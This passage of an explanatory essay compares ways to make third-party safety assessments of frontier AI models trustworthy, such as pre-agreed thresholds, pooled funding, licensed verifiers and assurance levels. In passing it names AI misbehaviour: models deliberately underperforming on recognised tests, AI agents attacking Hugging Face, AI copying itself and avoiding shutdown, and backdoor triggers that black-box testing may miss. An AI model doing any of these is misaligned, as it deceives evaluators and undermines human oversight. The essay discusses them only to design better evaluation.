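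People outside the collaboration felt even less bound by it. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that the consortium announced its first results in June 2023, with no outright winner. According to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*, 124 researchers signed an open letter that September calling integrated information theory "pseudoscience", apparently because of the press coverage. Some critics later argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*). Anyone who believes this has no reason to care how the theory did in an experiment, however fair the rules were.

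Another collaboration dealt with AI itself. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts the typical estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100 at 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

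Neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. A single test will probably not settle the general argument about AI risk, but a dispute over one flaw in one model should be much easier to settle.

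*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who have taken part in such projects, is slightly more encouraging. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. These are participants' own accounts, and people who agree to work with an opponent may be more open-minded than most. Still, adversarial collaborations seem to get opponents to accept the same data, even if they keep disagreeing about what the data mean.

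### Danger thresholds fixed before testing

Accepting the same data may be enough to decide whether to release a model. A developer and its critics can disagree about the future of humanity and still agree that a particular test score should delay a launch. METR asked for something similar when it pressed OpenAI for clear criteria on gpt-oss. Past adversarial collaborations suggest what such an agreement would need to contain.

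An agreement on how to respond to a test's results should commit the critics as well as the developer. For example, a developer and a biosecurity group could choose a set of unpublished virology questions. The developer would promise to delay the launch if its model, without safeguards, outscored the average virologist. The group would promise to stop claiming that this model gives expert help with viruses if it scored lower than most students. They would also have to specify the model version and how hard the testers would try to get good answers from it, because a weak attempt could keep the score down. An arbiter would hold the agreement and the questions.

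The agreement should also tie the score to an action. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could respond to a bad result by changing their claims about particular brain regions while keeping the core of the theory. A developer could similarly accept a high score and then argue that the test was never a good measure of danger. If it had already promised to delay the launch if the score was high, its opinion of the test would matter less.

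But sometimes the test is flawed. OpenAI had to replace a version of ProtocolQA that overestimated what models could do, and a rigid rule could have held up a harmless model. Mellers and colleagues' rule that each side may propose one more experiment would help. The developer could ask for one corrected test, with the arbiter's approval, while the launch waited. The delay would cost the developer money, which would discourage it from asking unless it expected a different result.

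Developers may train their models to score just below a fixed threshold, and a model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone anticipated, so a limit on virology scores would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

There seems to be no published case of a developer and an outside critic agreeing in advance on both the score and its consequence. CAISI committed in advance to its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek had no say in them and no launch depended on the result.

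### Pooled funding and assigned testers

An agreed threshold is little use if the developer can choose a lenient tester. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the figures they used in 2025, this came to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Assessors could use a protected channel to report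 attempts to interfere, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for the idea. But that reform also included repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy, so a fund that only distributes the money may achieve less.

Koivula and Tlaie's model is the TÜV, a group of German inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector that also insures the boiler loses money if it misses a crack. An AI assessor paid by a fund would not have this direct financial incentive. Insurers could supply some of it, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers charge less to developers that pass a credible assessment. They admit that this is harder for AI than for cars, because the worst risks from AI are global.

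Pooling the money also doesn't remove all of the industry's influence. Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund. A developer might welcome a harsh report on a rival, but no developer would gain from methods that made the whole industry look dangerous. The fund's board would therefore need enough outsiders to ensure that it chose demanding methods.

Assigning testers at random is difficult when there are so few of them. A draw among three biology groups is still better than letting the developer choose, but if one group is busy and another has just finished working for the same company, only one is left. Developers may also have sound security reasons to refuse a particular group. The fund could let them object, but it would decide whether the reason was good.

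A developer could still give an assigned tester four days and a restricted version of the model, so the fund would also need to set minimum terms for access, perhaps starting from AEF-1. According to Anthropic, independent evaluation still had no settled funding system in September 2026.

### Licensed verifiers and competition by leniency

The licensing laws and bills in the United States leave the checking to private groups. Brundage and colleagues see an advantage in private auditors because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the checking. The supply of private testers can grow. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

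The main objection is that verifiers may compete by being lenient, since a strict one may lose customers to the others. Investors who want a verifier to grow would add to the pressure to be lenient. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which designed the licensing model, uses the same worry to argue for licensing. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the laboratories for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

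A licence deters leniency only if a lenient verifier is likely enough to lose it. Suppose going easy on a client earns a verifier an extra $500,000 profit, and its licence is worth $10 million in future profit. The verifier then expects to profit from leniency if the chance of losing its licence as a result is below 5%.

To do that, the government first has to tell leniency from bad luck. Even the honest tester in the earlier invented example missed half of the flawed models, so one missed flaw would be weak evidence of leniency. The government could learn more by giving every verifier the same model, with flaws that only the government knew about. A verifier that missed most of them would be either careless or unskilled, and should not have a licence in either case. To catch a verifier that worked hard on this test but went easy on its clients, the government would also have to repeat some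 of the assessments that clients had paid for.

Besides standard contract terms, Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors in general that would also suit licensed auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction, would first have to observe a waiting period.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. This should work better than a licence that nobody reviews, but the nonprofit would need enough skill and access to recognise a bad audit.

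Most of these safeguards let the developer choose a verifier from the approved list, so verifiers can still attract customers by being lenient. The simplest way to prevent this is to assign verifiers by random draw. Licensing would work well with assignment, because it would determine which verifiers qualify for the draw.

After the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, a developer or a critic could reasonably worry that government officials in charge of licensing would favour verifiers who reached convenient conclusions. A nonprofit supervisor would somewhat reduce politicians' influence over individual licences, though not by much if the government can reject its standards. Licensing could also exclude small groups that can't manage the paperwork, so uninvited researchers should remain free to test public models without a licence.

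### Assurance levels

Readers can also mistake a careful but narrow assessment for proof that a company is safe. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are meant to prevent this by showing how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second level requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

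The levels cover the company's records and staff as well as its models. Tlaie and Farrell use a narrower scale that covers only access to the model. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the internal workings. An intermediate form lets them run any analysis but not copy the model, and full white-box access lets them examine everything.

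The tester's level of access matters because some conclusions can't be drawn from outputs alone. For example, a saboteur might have trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester with black-box access would have to guess the phrase, whereas one with grey-box access could look for inputs to which the model is unusually sensitive. A report that found no hidden trigger should therefore reassure readers much less if the tester had only black-box access.

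Brundage and colleagues also propose attaching conditions to each conclusion. If an audit assumes that a certain monitor is running and the company later switches it off, the conclusion would lapse automatically. This would help with models that change every few weeks, but only if someone notices the change.

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the company's safety. An audit at the second level could find a developer dangerously careless, while one at the lowest level could find no problems. Companies will be tempted to advertise a high level as if it meant they were safe. Deep access also would not make up for a weak audit team or a short deadline.

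Someone also has to decide which level an audit has reached, and auditors have a reason to rate their own work generously. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This gives them useful experience, but also an interest in a system that would increase demand for their services.

The proposal dates from January 2026, and no published experiment shows whether readers understand the levels or change their judgement because of them. The medical studies suggest that labels may not change readers' judgement, since many doctors read who had funded a trial and trusted it just as much. A label probably works better for a regulator or insurer that can insist on a minimum level than for members of the public who see it in a press release.

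The table sets out what each arrangement could repair and what it would leave untouched.

| Arrangement | What it could repair | Faults it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Body funded by both sides | Suspicion that one side bought the result | Slowness; reliance on the developer for records; evidence the public can't see |
| Opponents designing the test together | Complaints afterwards that the test was unfair | Disagreement about what the results mean; critics who took no part; no duty to act |
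| Thresholds fixed in advance | Moving the line after a bad score | Dangers nobody foresaw; weak or biased testing; models that fail on purpose |
| Pooled funding and assigned testers | The tester's need to please the developer | Poor access and short deadlines; shared industry interests; shortage of testers |
| Licensed verifiers | Incompetent testers, and dishonest ones if somebody checks their work | The developer's choice among licence holders; competition by leniency; political pressure |
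| Assurance levels | Readers who take a narrow assessment for a full one | Who picks and pays the auditor; the auditor's skill; whether anyone acts on the finding |
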